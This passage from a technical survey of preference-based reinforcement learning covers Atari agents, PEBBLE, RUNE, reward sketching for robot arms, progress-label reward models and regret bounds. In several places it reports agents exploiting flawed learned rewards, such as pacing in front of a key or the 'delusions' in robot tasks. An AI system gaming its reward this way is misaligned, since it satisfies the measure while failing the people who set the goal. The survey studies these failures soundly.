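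| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |

On Montezuma's Revenge, the agent scored less than a tenth of what the player did, but an agent trained on the real score did not do much better. Most of the remaining difficulty is therefore in learning to play the game, not in learning what the expert wants. On Private Eye, the agent trained with preferences did worse than one trained by imitation alone, unless the system added the automatic labels.

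Demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro, where the human demonstrator played badly. An agent trained on preferences alone reached about 1,600 points, more than twice the demonstrator's average, while imitation lowered the scores of the agents that used demonstrations. When Ibarz and colleagues gradually phased out the imitation term, the Enduro agent improved, but the agents on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye got worse. A user of the method would have to know in advance whether the demonstrations were good enough to keep imitating.

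The Enduro result also shows how much exploration depends on the learning algorithm. Christiano et al.'s system had scored zero on Enduro with synthetic labels, although it had somewhat fewer of them. On BeamRider the older system did better, scoring about 10,000 points to the new one's 3,000.

Demonstrations take little time if someone can give them. At 15 frames per second, the five runs of Montezuma's Revenge lasted about 20 minutes, while 6,800 answers take about nine hours at the team's rate of 750 an hour. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

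### When people tried to guide the exploration

The team also tested its method with labels from contractors, which worked better than synthetic labels only on BeamRider and clearly worse on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. A similar preference had helped Christiano et al.'s agent on Enduro, but here it created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated a movement without getting any further.

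In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from missing, because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which don't affect the game's score, and the agent became passive. Between 5% and 10% of the contractors' answers were mistakes. Synthetic errors at that rate had little effect in most games, but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge, where informative answers are rare.

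### A finished reward model and a new agent

Ibarz and colleagues also tested whether a finished reward model could train a new agent without further questions. For each game they froze the reward model from the most successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better on any of the nine games than an agent that had trained alongside its reward model, even though the frozen model had already been trained on all 6,800 answers. On Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse.

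On those three games, the predicted reward kept rising while the real score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the reward model overrated. One weakness of the reward model was that it mistimed rewards. In most games, the learned reward matched the score closely over spans of 1,000 steps, but less closely over spans of 25. If the model gives the reward while the agent walks up to a key, instead of when it picks the key up, the agent can earn more by walking back and forth in front of the key than by taking it.

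The team saw temporary drops in the score during normal training, when the expert could still correct such behaviour, but saw lasting drops only with a frozen reward model. The frozen-model result goes further than Christiano et al.'s experiment with early questions in Pong, where the clips showed only a beginner's play. These reward models had been trained on answers from an entire successful run, and a new agent still found errors in them.

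### Exploring without a goal

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) replaced demonstrations with a short period of exploration before the first question. While exploring, the agent earns a reward for visiting states unlike those it has already seen. This requires neither a skilled player nor any information about the task.

The aim is to maximise the entropy of the visited states, H(s) = −E[log p(s)], which is high when the agent spreads its time over many different states. The density p(s) is hard to estimate for a robot with many joints, so Lee and colleagues use distances instead. If even the k-th nearest stored state is far away, the agent has rarely been in this region. The exploration reward is

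r(s) = log ‖s − sₖ‖,

where sₖ is the k-th nearest neighbour of s among all the stored states. The system also divides this reward by a running estimate of its standard deviation.

Suppose a robot moves along a line and has visited positions 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0, and k is 2. The second-nearest neighbour of 0.1 is 0.1 away, which gives a reward of log 0.1 = −2.30. For position 2.0, the distance is 1.8 and the reward is log 1.8 = 0.59, so the robot learns to go there. Once it has also visited 1.9 and 2.1, the reward at 2.0 falls to −2.30, and the robot has to go elsewhere for a higher reward.

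This exploration lasts 10,000 steps, or about ten runs on the walking tasks. The ordinary loop then starts with a policy that already moves in varied ways and a store of varied behaviour to draw the first clips from.

### Recomputing the rewards of old experience

PEBBLE's other main component is relabelling, which means recomputing the reward of every stored step each time the reward model changes. Unlike Christiano et al.'s system, PEBBLE learns from stored steps as well as new ones, using a standard algorithm called soft actor-critic.

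Suppose an early reward model gives lunging forward a reward of 0.8, and the expert's next answers lower this to 0.1. Without relabelling, thousands of stored lunges would keep the reward of 0.8, and training on them would continue to reinforce lunging. Relabelling changes all their rewards to 0.1, so the agent can learn from the new answers without making any new movements.

Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann had already recalculated stored rewards in 2016, and the 2018 Atari system computed rewards afresh whenever it drew steps from its store. PEBBLE combined this recalculation with exploration before the first question to the expert, and measured how much each contributed.

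### What PEBBLE achieved

The main tests used synthetic labels and ten runs per setting. On three simulated walking and running tasks (Walker, Cheetah and the four-legged Quadruped), PEBBLE with 1,400 answers matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. For comparison, Lee and colleagues rebuilt Christiano et al.'s method with PPO, a newer learning algorithm. This version did not match PPO trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 answers.

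PEBBLE also matched training with the true reward on six simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. These tasks needed far more answers, with budgets from 2,500 to 10,000 on four of them and 25,000 or 50,000 on the other two. At the Atari team's rate of 750 an hour, 50,000 answers would take about 67 hours.

On Quadruped, relabelling alone brought a large improvement, and exploring beforehand improved both the speed of learning and the final result. Lee and colleagues attribute the gain from exploration to more informative questions. But exploration also gives the policy a better start and fills the store with useful experience, so the questions may not account for the whole gain. Adding exploration to the PPO method, which cannot reuse the stored steps, still helped on Quadruped and Walker.

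The researchers then taught robots new behaviours by giving the answers themselves. Hopper learned a backflip from 50 answers, compared with 900 in Christiano et al.'s study, and Quadruped learned to wave a front leg from 200. A Walker trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward achieved the maximum score while walking on one leg, but it learned to walk on both when trained on 200 human answers instead. These were demonstrations by people who knew the algorithm well, and nobody compared the two backflips under the same conditions.

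### Seeking out what the reward models dispute

PEBBLE's initial exploration treats all unfamiliar states alike, including ones the expert would never care about. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, add a bonus that continues after the questions begin. Their method, RUNE, gives the agent the total reward

r(s, a) = mean of the ensemble's predictions + β · their standard deviation.

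The bonus sends the agent towards behaviour for which the reward models' predictions differ, so that it can appear in later questions. The weight β starts at 0.05 and shrinks during training. If three models predict 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the mean prediction plus the bonus is about 0.52 at the starting weight, so the agent would still prefer an action for which all three predict 0.6. The bonus matters mainly between actions with similar predicted rewards.

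The table shows success rates on robot-arm tasks at the smaller of the two budgets that Liang and colleagues tried with PEBBLE.

| Task | Answers | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 5,000 | 94% | 99% |
| Sweep Into | 5,000 | 80% | 90% |
| Door Unlock | 2,500 | 64% | 80% |
| Door Open | 2,000 | 90% | 100% |
| Door Close | 500 | 80% | 100% |
| Window Close | 500 | 86% | 99% |

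RUNE did at least as well everywhere, but each figure is an average of only five runs. On Door Unlock, the standard deviation between runs was 40 percentage points or more for both methods.

Liang and colleagues also tried three other bonuses on top of PEBBLE. One was state entropy, and the other two rewarded the agent for reaching situations where learned models of the dynamics made wrong or conflicting predictions. All three sped up learning, but RUNE's bonus sped it up the most. In these experiments, exploring what was uncertain about the preferences helped more than exploring what was uncertain about the system.

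### Reward models that also learn the dynamics

A reward model normally trains only on clips that the expert has compared, although the agent has stored far more experience. Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022), in *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, also use the rest of that experience. One part of their network turns a state and an action into a compact description, and trains without the expert's answers by predicting a similar description of the next state. A linear layer then learns from the expert's answers to turn the description into a reward.

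If two actions lead to nearly the same next state, their descriptions should be similar, so the expert's answer about one also affects the predicted reward of the other. The method uses the learned dynamics only to help the reward model generalise, not to plan.

The table gives performance relative to a policy trained on the true reward, averaged over ten runs. The middle column uses the better of two ways to train the prediction.

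| Task | PEBBLE, 50 answers | With dynamics, 50 answers | PEBBLE, 500 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 21% | 66% | 74% |
| Quadruped | 38% | 83% | 56% |
| Cheetah | 35% | 70% | 86% |

In an extended version, *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) conclude that the method matches PEBBLE with a tenth of the answers. By these figures, it did better than that on Quadruped and somewhat worse on Walker and Cheetah. To check that the gain came from the dynamics and not just from an extra training task, they trained a reward model to recognise altered versions of the same image. With 50 answers, this image task had almost no effect.

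The gains were smaller with the robot arm. Successive states there look nearly the same, and one of the two training methods often failed by giving every state the same description, which makes the prediction perfect but useless. The other method avoided this and raised performance on Button Press from 37% to 49% with 2,500 answers, but brought no improvement with 10,000.

### Simulated experts with human weaknesses

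Almost all of these comparisons rely on a program that always chooses the clip with the higher true reward. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark with five imperfect simulated experts.

| Simulated expert | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher total reward |
| Stochastic | Picks according to the Bradley-Terry model |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
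| Skipping | Declines to answer if neither clip earns much |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the totals are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each clip |

The myopic expert discounts each earlier step by another 10%, so the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the weight in its judgment.

PEBBLE did better than the PPO version of Christiano et al.'s method in most tests, but both often performed poorly with the mistaken and stochastic experts. Christiano et al.'s allowance for 10% random answers barely helped. On Quadruped, the skipping and equal experts were more useful than the oracle, probably because the oracle picks a winner even when two clips are almost equally good, and training treats that answer the same as a strong preference.

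The benchmark also adds to the mixed evidence on how to choose questions. On Quadruped, choosing uncertain pairs worked better than choosing at random, even though the equal expert called more of those pairs ties. Choosing pairs to cover as many different states as possible was no better than choosing at random. The timing of questions also made little difference, whether the system asked most of them early, asked most of them late or asked them at a steady rate.

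Methods that look better with an oracle can lose their advantage when the expert is less reliable. Metcalf and colleagues tested several methods with oracle, mistaken, stochastic and equal experts. Averaged over all four, PEBBLE reached 53% of the performance possible with the true reward, compared with 46% for RUNE and 50% for MRN, which adjusts the reward model according to how well the agent's value estimates fit the answers. RUNE's and MRN's inventors had reported improvements over earlier methods. The more robust version of the dynamics-aware method reached 68%, and its advantage was especially large when answers were wrong. But unreliable experts do not fully explain RUNE's result, since it also trailed PEBBLE on Button Press with the oracle.

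### Exploration methods in 2025 and 2026

The best recent results on the robot-arm tasks come from Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*. Their exploration bonus depends on the ratio

density of a position in the preference data / density of that position in the agent's recent experience.

A position that makes up 10% of the preference data but only 2% of recent experience has a ratio of 5. If it made up 20% of recent experience, the ratio would be 0.5. The agent therefore returns to places that the expert seems to favour but the agent seldom visits. The method also changes its questions by choosing pairs of clips in which the robot's hand moves clearly and in different directions, so that a person could easily tell them apart.

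| Method | Average success after 500,000 steps | After 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 48% | 53% |
| Hu and colleagues' recent-behaviour method | 45% | 53% |
| MRN | 50% | 54% |
| RUNE | 56% | 60% |
| SENIOR added to PEBBLE | 76% | 86% |
| SENIOR added to MRN | 88% | 97% |

These are averages over six tasks with five runs each, and an error-free program gave all the answers. Ni and colleagues tried three decay rates for the bonus and report the best, and Liang and colleagues had tuned theirs similarly. With a human expert, trying each further setting would require a new set of answers. SENIOR also outperformed the other methods on four tasks with a physical robot.

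The ratio can only guide the agent towards behaviour that has already appeared in the preference data. In *PB²*, Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) focus more on behaviour that has not. They argue that a single agent gets stuck because it keeps producing clips that suit its current reward model, and that asking only about recent behaviour makes this worse. They train a population of policies instead. One policy maximises the learned reward, and the others also earn a bonus if a classifier can tell from a state which policy visited it. A policy whose learned reward drops below a set fraction of the first policy's loses this bonus until it catches up, so that policies do not differ merely by performing badly.

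The simulated experts in these tests answered inconsistently when two clips had similar total rewards. This substantially hurt the existing methods but had much less effect on the population, whose clips were more distinct. Driss and colleagues tested walking and navigation, while Ni and colleagues tested robot arms, so their results do not show which method explores better.

PEBBLE remains the usual starting point. Ni and colleagues used PEBBLE's initial exploration for every method in their comparison, and the population method begins with it too. *PRIMT* (2025), which uses large pretrained models to give feedback, builds all the methods it compares on PEBBLE, including the relabelling. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) begins its review of interactive methods with PEBBLE, then lists later work that includes RIME, which filters out answers that are probably wrong,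 and a method that learns from ties by giving the two clips similar rewards.

Goal-free exploration has not yet replaced demonstrations on the hardest problems. The B-Pref benchmark deliberately leaves out camera images and tasks with rare rewards, and the tests of PEBBLE, RUNE, SENIOR and the population method include nothing like Montezuma's Revenge. An agent that visits many different joint positions will probably produce some useful walking movements within 10,000 steps, but it is much less likely to find by chance the long sequence of correct moves that leads to a key in Montezuma's Revenge.

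## Cabi et al. (2020): sketched rewards for a shared store of robot data

PEBBLE and the methods built on it gather new experience for every task. This is easy in a simulator, but a physical robot works in real time, and a million steps at ten per second take 28 hours. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (2019), Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues at DeepMind instead kept every recording and reused it for later tasks. The paper appeared at a robotics conference in 2020.

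The team recorded over 400 hours of a robot arm handling objects in a basket, regardless of what the arm was doing. For each new task, people judged a small share of the recordings, and a reward model fitted to their judgements scored the rest.

### The cycle

1. A person controls the arm remotely to demonstrate the new task. About 15% of these demonstrations fail.
2. All recordings go into a searchable database called NeverEnding Storage, with video, sensor readings and actions.
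3. People watch some of the episodes, including ones from other tasks, and draw a curve of the robot's progress for each. The team calls this reward sketching.
4. A reward model learns from the sketches.
5. The reward model scores every step in the store.
6. An offline reinforcement learning method trains a policy on the scored recordings, without using the robot.
7. The policy runs on the robot. The new recordings go into the store, people sketch some of them, and the cycle continues from step 4.

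The way a block slides or falls does not depend on the task, so old recordings stay useful when the goal changes. A failed attempt at stacking may contain a successful lift. Earlier methods rescored stored steps for a single task, whereas here each new task gets its own reward model, which also scores recordings made for other purposes. The store can keep growing while the annotation needed for a new task stays about the same.

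The experiments used two parts of the store, one with rigid objects in three colours and one with a soft ball, a rope and a cloth. The categories in the table overlap, and the totals include recordings for other tasks.

| Type of recording | Rigid objects | Soft objects |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control by a person | 31.9 hours | 15.8 hours |
| Lifting the green object, or the cloth | 41.3 hours | 66.0 hours |
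| Stacking green on red | 56.1 hours | – |
| Random scripted movement | 70.9 hours | 32.1 hours |
| All recordings | 193.3 hours | 191.2 hours |

In the random recordings, a script moves the arm to random places and opens and closes the gripper at random times. The arm mostly moves through empty air, but sometimes it pushes an object or picks one up. This is undirected exploration, and nobody has to know what the data will be for.

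### Drawing progress as a curve

To sketch an episode, a person moves a cursor through the video and draws a curve below it that shows how close the robot seems to finishing the task. The curve runs from 0 to 1, with a green band at the top reserved for frames in which the task is done. One person can annotate hundreds of frames a minute. People sketched 894 episodes for the lifting task, 1,201 for stacking and 585 for the cloth task, between 1.6% and 3.2% of the episodes available for each. An episode has up to 200 frames, so even at 200 frames a minute the stacking sketches would take at most about 20 hours.

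One sketched curve provides many comparisons between frames. If it rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 200 frames, 12,880 pairs of frames differ in height by more than 0.2, the smallest difference the method uses. These comparisons are far from independent, but asking an expert to compare two clips yields only one comparison.

The reward model learns mainly from how frames rank within each episode, although training it to predict the heights would be simplest. Cabi and colleagues found that annotators largely agreed on which of two moments in an episode was better but used the scale differently. One person might draw a gripper holding the block at 0.3 and another at 0.6, although both would put it above an empty gripper.

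Let s(x) be the height of the sketch at frame x and r(x) the predicted reward. For two frames x and y of the same episode, the ranking loss is

L_rank = max{0, r(x) − r(y) + 0.1} if s(y) − s(x) > 0.2, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the sketch gives x a height of 0.3 and y a height of 0.6. The difference is above 0.2, so the pair counts toward the loss. If the model predicts 0.5 for x and 0.45 for y, it has the order wrong, and the loss is 0.5 − 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.15. The loss falls to zero once the prediction for y is at least 0.1 higher than the one for x, for example with predictions of 0.45 for x and 0.55 for y. The required gap is the same 0.1 for a pair sketched at 0.1 and 0.9.

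The other loss concerns whether the task is done:

L_success = max{0, 0.9 − r(x)} if s(x) > 0.85, and max{0, r(x) − 0.7} if s(x) < 0.85.

The model should thus predict at least 0.9 for a finished task and at most 0.7 for an unfinished one. The total loss is L_rank + 10 · L_success. If the sketch shows a finished task and the model predicts 0.8, the shortfall of 0.1 adds 1.0 to the total, almost seven times as much as the ranking error above. L_success gives all episodes a common scale. Annotators have to agree on when a task is finished, but not on the value of a half-finished attempt.

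One conference reviewer of Cabi and colleagues' paper thought six constants were too many for a loss function and suggested using only the order. Another asked whether comparisons between moments could replace the drawing.

### Success rates and what they depend on

Most of the store has little to do with any one task, so the team drew a quarter of each training batch from the task's own recordings and the rest from the whole store. The offline method predicts a distribution of future reward for each action, rather than just its average.

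The researchers then tested the policies on the physical robot in three conditions. The easiest used plain green blocks and large red objects, the hard one used more varied objects and positions, and the third used green objects that the robot had never seen. The table gives success rates in that order.

| Training | Lifting: easy / hard / new | Stacking: easy / hard / new |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 80% / 80% / 50% | 60% / 40% / 40% |
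| Without random movement | 80% / 70% / 20% | 50% / 30% / 30% |
| Only the task's own recordings | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 10% / 0% |
| Predicting only average reward | 30% / 20% / 10% | 20% / 0% / 0% |

The policy for lifting a cloth succeeded in 74% of 50 episodes with random starting positions.

Each figure in the table comes from only ten starting positions, and six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%. Pooled across the three conditions, the full method succeeded 21 times out of 30 at lifting and 14 out of 30 at stacking, while policies trained only on the task's own recordings succeeded 0 times at lifting and once at stacking. That difference is much too large to be chance. The evidence that random movement helps is weaker, with 21 successes at lifting compared with 17 without it, and 14 at stacking compared with 11. The largest gap was for lifting new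 objects, where random movement raised the count from two successes to five.

Cabi and colleagues attribute the benefit of the shared store to its variety. An offline learner can't try out an action it overrates, so it needs recordings that show where such actions lead. But the shared store also held much more data than the task's own recordings, which made up only 41 of its 193 hours for lifting, so the experiment does not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

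### Reward delusions and their repair

In early rounds, the policies often exploited "delusions", the team's term for undesired behaviour that the reward model scores highly. To correct a delusion, a person sketches rewards for some of the episodes in which it appears. The team then retrains the reward model with these sketches and trains a new policy on the new rewards. Each task typically took two or three such rounds.

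The first stacking policy picked up the green block and dropped it, the second tried to place it on the red one, and the third succeeded. They trained on about 82%, 94% and 100% of the final dataset, so the additional recordings, as well as the better reward model, may explain part of the improvement.

Christiano and colleagues had found that questions must continue while the policy learns. Here they continue at long intervals, because each policy trains for 400,000 updates before anyone sees what it does. This resembles greedy querying, which can waste a great deal of interaction. In this case the waste is mostly computation, because training uses no robot time and even a policy trained on a mistaken reward adds recordings to the store.

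People also chose what to sketch. In the first round they annotated randomly sampled demonstrations, and later mostly the policies' own episodes. One reviewer of the paper called the repair procedure ad hoc and asked how often people had to intervene. Another noted that the paper did not describe the annotators' experience. A person watching the robot can notice a delusion that would not show up as disagreement within an ensemble, since reward models trained on the same sketches may all make the same mistake, but the number of sketches needed then depends on the person watching.

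### Learning to insert a USB key in a day

Cabi and colleagues also trained a policy from scratch on the robot, without the shared store, while a person refined the reward model. The robot had to insert a USB key into a computer using only images from a camera on its wrist. The team first collected and sketched 100 demonstrations, and the person added about 65 sketches during training. Averaged over three repetitions, the success rate passed 80% within eight hours.

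Insertion took far fewer sketches than the other tasks, but the robot had to run throughout, and the experience it gathered was used for only one task. Insertion also involved less variety, because the gripper always started within a cube 6 cm wide and didn't have to handle new shapes.

### What a sketch leaves out

Sketching works when a person can tell which of two moments is closer to the goal. Walking is hard to sketch because it is a cycle, so no moment is further along than another. Tasks in which speed matters are also hard to sketch. Comparisons of short clips can handle both cases, and people used them to teach Hopper to do repeated backflips.

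The ranking loss compares frames only within an episode, so it also can't capture preferences between episodes. Suppose one robot sets a glass down gently and another bangs it down, and both glasses survive. Each curve rises to the green band. The expert could draw the rough run's curve lower, but only the success loss could register the difference, and only if that curve stayed below 0.85.

### Progress labels in 2025 and 2026

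Many recent robotics methods also learn from progress, but people rarely draw it for them. The easiest label to obtain is elapsed time, which gives frame 40 of a 100-frame demonstration a value of 0.4. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows why this fails on long tasks such as folding a T-shirt. Some shirts take much longer to flatten than others, so a flattened shirt could receive any label from 0.2 to 0.8.

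Their annotators instead mark where each subtask begins and ends. Each subtask then counts for a fixed share of the progress, equal to its average share of the time. Suppose one person flattens a shirt in 20 seconds and folds it in 60, while another takes 120 seconds to flatten it and 60 to fold it. Measured by elapsed time, progress when the shirt is flat is 0.25 in the first recording and 0.67 in the second. With shared subtask proportions, it is 0.46 in both. Chen and colleagues used the resulting progress model to give more weight to useful parts of the demonstrations. Their policy folded 83% of shirts that started flat and 67% of crumpled ones, compared with 8% and 0% for plain imitation.

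Elapsed time can also be a misleading measure of progress within a subtask. *Not All Actions Contribute Equally* (2026) points out that a person who overshoots during precise work may be physically farther from success in a later frame than in an earlier one. It therefore measures progress by the shortest path to the goal through states seen in the demonstrations.

A progress model also needs examples of mistakes. Some methods create them by playing successful demonstrations backwards, but Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* that reversed video can be physically implausible. They provide 3,156 real episodes annotated with stages and errors such as dropped objects.

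In *Grana*, Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared ways of annotating progress, using 12 annotators and 100 recordings. Two reviewers checked whether each annotation followed the rules.

| Annotation | Accepted without revision | Minutes per minute of video |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical progress scores | 76% | 2.6 |
| Subtask boundaries | 96% | 1.1 |
| Boundaries and marks for poor or failed actions | 90% | 1.5 |

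The result fits the earlier finding that people disagree about the scale, although numerical scores are not quite the same as a drawn curve. Marking only the subtask boundaries is quickest, but it misses failures within a subtask. With the additional marks, a program can construct the curve. If a robot has finished six of nine subtasks and is halfway through inserting a screw, its progress is 6.5/9. If it drops the screw, its progress falls to 6/9 because the finished subtasks still count.

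### Why order alone is not enough

*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the ranking idea in reward sketching. Its model learns to predict elapsed time from clean demonstrations and to rank frames from imperfect ones. If a cup slips out of the gripper, the frames after the fall should score lower, by a margin, than those before it, and nobody has to specify how much progress was lost.

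They also trained a model on the order without the time labels, much as the reviewer had suggested for reward sketching. It satisfied 59% of the order relations in new recordings, compared with 54% for the combined model. But its predictions were all close to zero and varied by only 0.002 within a recording, compared with 0.51 for the combined model, so a policy could learn almost nothing from them. In reward sketching, the success loss helps prevent this kind of collapse by requiring a gap between finished and unfinished frames.

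On three insertion tasks with real robots, 30 minutes of training with the combined model led to an average success rate of 60.0%, compared with 23.3% for a reward for success alone. On three tasks that involved moving objects, the rates were 90.0% and 66.7%. The reward model adapted to each task using five successful and five imperfect recordings, and marking the events in the imperfect ones took about a minute per task.

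### General-purpose reward models

A sketched reward model covers only one task, so each new task needs new sketches. Researchers now also train reward models that take a video and a written instruction and estimate progress on tasks that were not in their training data. These models start from vision-language models, which already connect images with text.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score whole episodes from 1 to 5, because people label five levels more consistently than a continuous scale. Most available recordings show successes, so the team created failures by keeping the video and changing the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure when the instruction is changed to "clean the pot". They then trained policies on a real arm with different sources of reward and tested each policy 20 times.

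| Source of reward | Moving a toy | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The trained model replaced much of the person's work on the drawer, but less of it on the toy. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is a 2025 Google model with robotics training.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) added comparisons between whole trajectories. Its dataset contains over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, including many failures without progress labels. A program pairs a failure with a success on the same task and records the success as better, so the comparisons need no further human answers. On recordings from new scenes, the correlation between the model's ranking of attempts and the true order was 0.31 with progress labels alone, 0.54 with comparisons added, and 0.64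 with the failed trajectories as well. In a real-robot test, Robometer's rewards raised a policy's success rate from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes. With RoboReward's scores, it reached 55%.

Comparisons between trajectories helped less when Nie and colleagues tested them on four simulated tasks. Success averaged over training was 19.6% with elapsed-time labels, 19.4% with trajectory comparisons added, and 36.7% with order relations within trajectories. Comparing two runs shows that one went wrong but not when it did, which is the credit assignment problem that Wirth and Fürnkranz faced in 2013.

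The model from Cao and colleagues learned from 200 mostly short tasks and had the lowest error on 50 new ones. Its rewards also led to the best policies on two new tasks, with 65.0% success at inserting a star and 66.7% at moving tubes. The best competing rewards led to 50.0% and 41.7%, but each policy had only 20 trials on the first task and 12 on the second. For long assembly tasks, the model still benefited from 15 annotated recordings.

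The same study tried OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as a reward model without training it on robot progress. On a ten-part car assembly, its root mean square error was 1.58 subtasks when it judged progress directly, and 0.52 when it first identified the current subtask and then judged progress within it. The smaller model reached 0.39 after training on the 15 recordings. It took 0.16 seconds per judgement, while GPT-6 Astra took 42 seconds and cost about $38 per recording.

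### Credit for the wrong object

General reward models can also register progress that hasn't happened. In *ARS*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested several of them on simulated scenes with two objects. Each video showed a robot correctly moving one object, and the instruction named either that object or the other one. The simulator confirmed that the gripper never approached the other object, so the models' progress estimates should have stayed flat when the instruction named it.

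Robometer's predictions rose 76% of the time in the mismatched videos. Its training included mismatched instructions, partly to prevent this. Liang and colleagues also criticised RoboReward for rewarding work on the wrong object. The reward model from *SOLE-R1* (2026), which was designed to be harder to exploit, gave rising scores 64% of the time.

Hu and colleagues correct such errors without new human labels. A general vision-language model lists the events in a recording, checks each against the relevant frames and revises the progress curve. When it checked Robometer's predictions, the share of time with false progress fell from 76% to 8.5%. The method works on finished recordings, because telling whether a grasp succeeded may require a later frame.

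They also used their progress estimates to choose which recorded actions a policy should imitate. In simulation, this raised the success rate by 13.7 percentage points over imitating the same recordings without selection. On a real screw-fastening task, the success rate rose from 58.0% to 81.5%. However, the policy that scored 58.0% had learned only from demonstrations, so part of the gain may come from the additional recordings.

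### The cycle with success labels

The closest recent counterpart to the full cycle is *π\*0.6*, from the company Physical Intelligence. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) record robots attempting a task, add the recordings to earlier data and retrain the policy offline. People judge only whether each episode succeeded, but can also take over the controls to correct a mistake.

A second network predicts how many steps remain until success. Suppose it predicts 300 steps before a group of actions and 220 afterwards, and the actions took 50 steps. The robot got 80 steps closer to success in 50 steps, so the advantage is 30. A group of actions is labeled positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold and negative otherwise, except that human corrections always count as positive. The policy learns from both kinds, and at run time it is conditioned to produce positive actions.

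After learning from its own attempts with this method, the model made more than twice as many successful espressos per hour as before, and successfully folded more than twice as many items in a varied laundry task. The method can also adapt to a stricter expert. When success required a T-shirt's collar to face up, two rounds of 600 attempts produced a policy that succeeded 97% of the time.

The expert's answers define what counts as success, and the method assumes that faster successful runs are better. An expert who wants the shirt handled slowly and gently has to include that in the definition of success. Amin and colleagues also describe their exploration as largely greedy, since it relies on random variation in the policy and on human corrections to find new solutions. That is reasonable for a policy that already performs the task fairly well, but the expert can't approve a better way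 to fold a shirt if the robot never tries it.

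## Algorithms with proven bounds on episodes and questions

The evidence for almost all the methods so far comes from experiments. An experiment can show that a robot learned to fold shirts, but not that it tried enough alternatives to find the best way. Theorists have designed algorithms that provably explore enough, and have worked out how many episodes (complete runs of a policy) and expert answers these algorithms need.

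### Regret

In each round, the agent runs two policies, π and π′, and the expert compares the two trajectories. Regret is the reward the agent loses by not running the best policy both times, added up over T rounds:

R(T) = Σₜ [2V* − V(πₜ) − V(πₜ′)].

V(π) is the average total reward of policy π, and V* is that of the best policy. In the earlier example, corridor A was worth 0.42 more than corridor B. A robot that walks down each corridor once per round therefore has a regret of 42 after 100 rounds, and its regret keeps growing at the same rate. If regret grows only as √T, the average loss per round shrinks as 1/√T, so it falls to a tenth after a hundred times as many rounds.

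Other proofs bound the number of rounds or answers needed to find a policy whose value is within ε of V*. This number usually grows as 1/ε², so halving ε requires four times as many rounds or answers. Such a bound doesn't measure how badly the agent behaves while learning. That is acceptable in a simulator, but regret is the better measure in a hospital, where every run affects a patient.

When the expert compares two runs, regret stops growing only if both runs use the best policy. But two runs of the same policy may differ only by chance, and the agent then learns little from the expert's answer.

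### Two draws from the current beliefs

*Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) proved the first regret bound for this setting. Its algorithm keeps one probability distribution over possible dynamics and another over possible rewards.

1. The algorithm draws one set of dynamics and one set of rewards at random from these distributions, and computes the best policy for them.
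2. It makes two fresh draws and computes a second policy.
3. The agent runs both policies, and the expert says which trajectory is better.
4. The algorithm updates its beliefs about the dynamics from the transitions it observed, and its beliefs about the rewards from the expert's answer.

Updating the dynamics only takes counting. For the rewards, let x be the difference between the two trajectories in how often they visited each state-action pair, and let y be ½ or −½ depending on the answer. The estimated rewards are

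r̂ = M⁻¹ Σ yx, with M = λI + Σ xxᵀ,

where λ is a constant that keeps the estimates stable. The algorithm draws rewards from a normal distribution around r̂ with covariance β²M⁻¹, where β sets the overall spread. The draws vary most for rewards on which past comparisons gave little information.

If we treat the estimates in the corridor example as normal distributions with their standard errors, corridor A comes out ahead in about 89% of draws, and the robot walks down two different corridors in about 20% of rounds. As the estimates become more precise, the robot chooses the worse corridor less often, without anyone having to set a schedule.

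Novoseller and colleagues proved that regret eventually grows no faster than

S√(2AT log A),

with S states, A actions and T counting single steps. The bound is an average over problems drawn from the algorithm's initial beliefs. It is also asymptotic, so it does not say how many episodes pass before this rate applies. The proof assumes that the chance of preferring a trajectory rises in a straight line with the difference in total reward, instead of following the Bradley-Terry curve.

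In simulation, the algorithm clearly outperformed Wirth and Fürnkranz's EPMC on three kinds of task and came close to a version that was given the true rewards. One task was RiverSwim, where a small reward is easy to find and a large one lies at the other end of a chain of six states. Most variants did better on RiverSwim when the simulated expert was slightly noisy, because nearly error-free answers made it harder for the agent to move on from the small reward.

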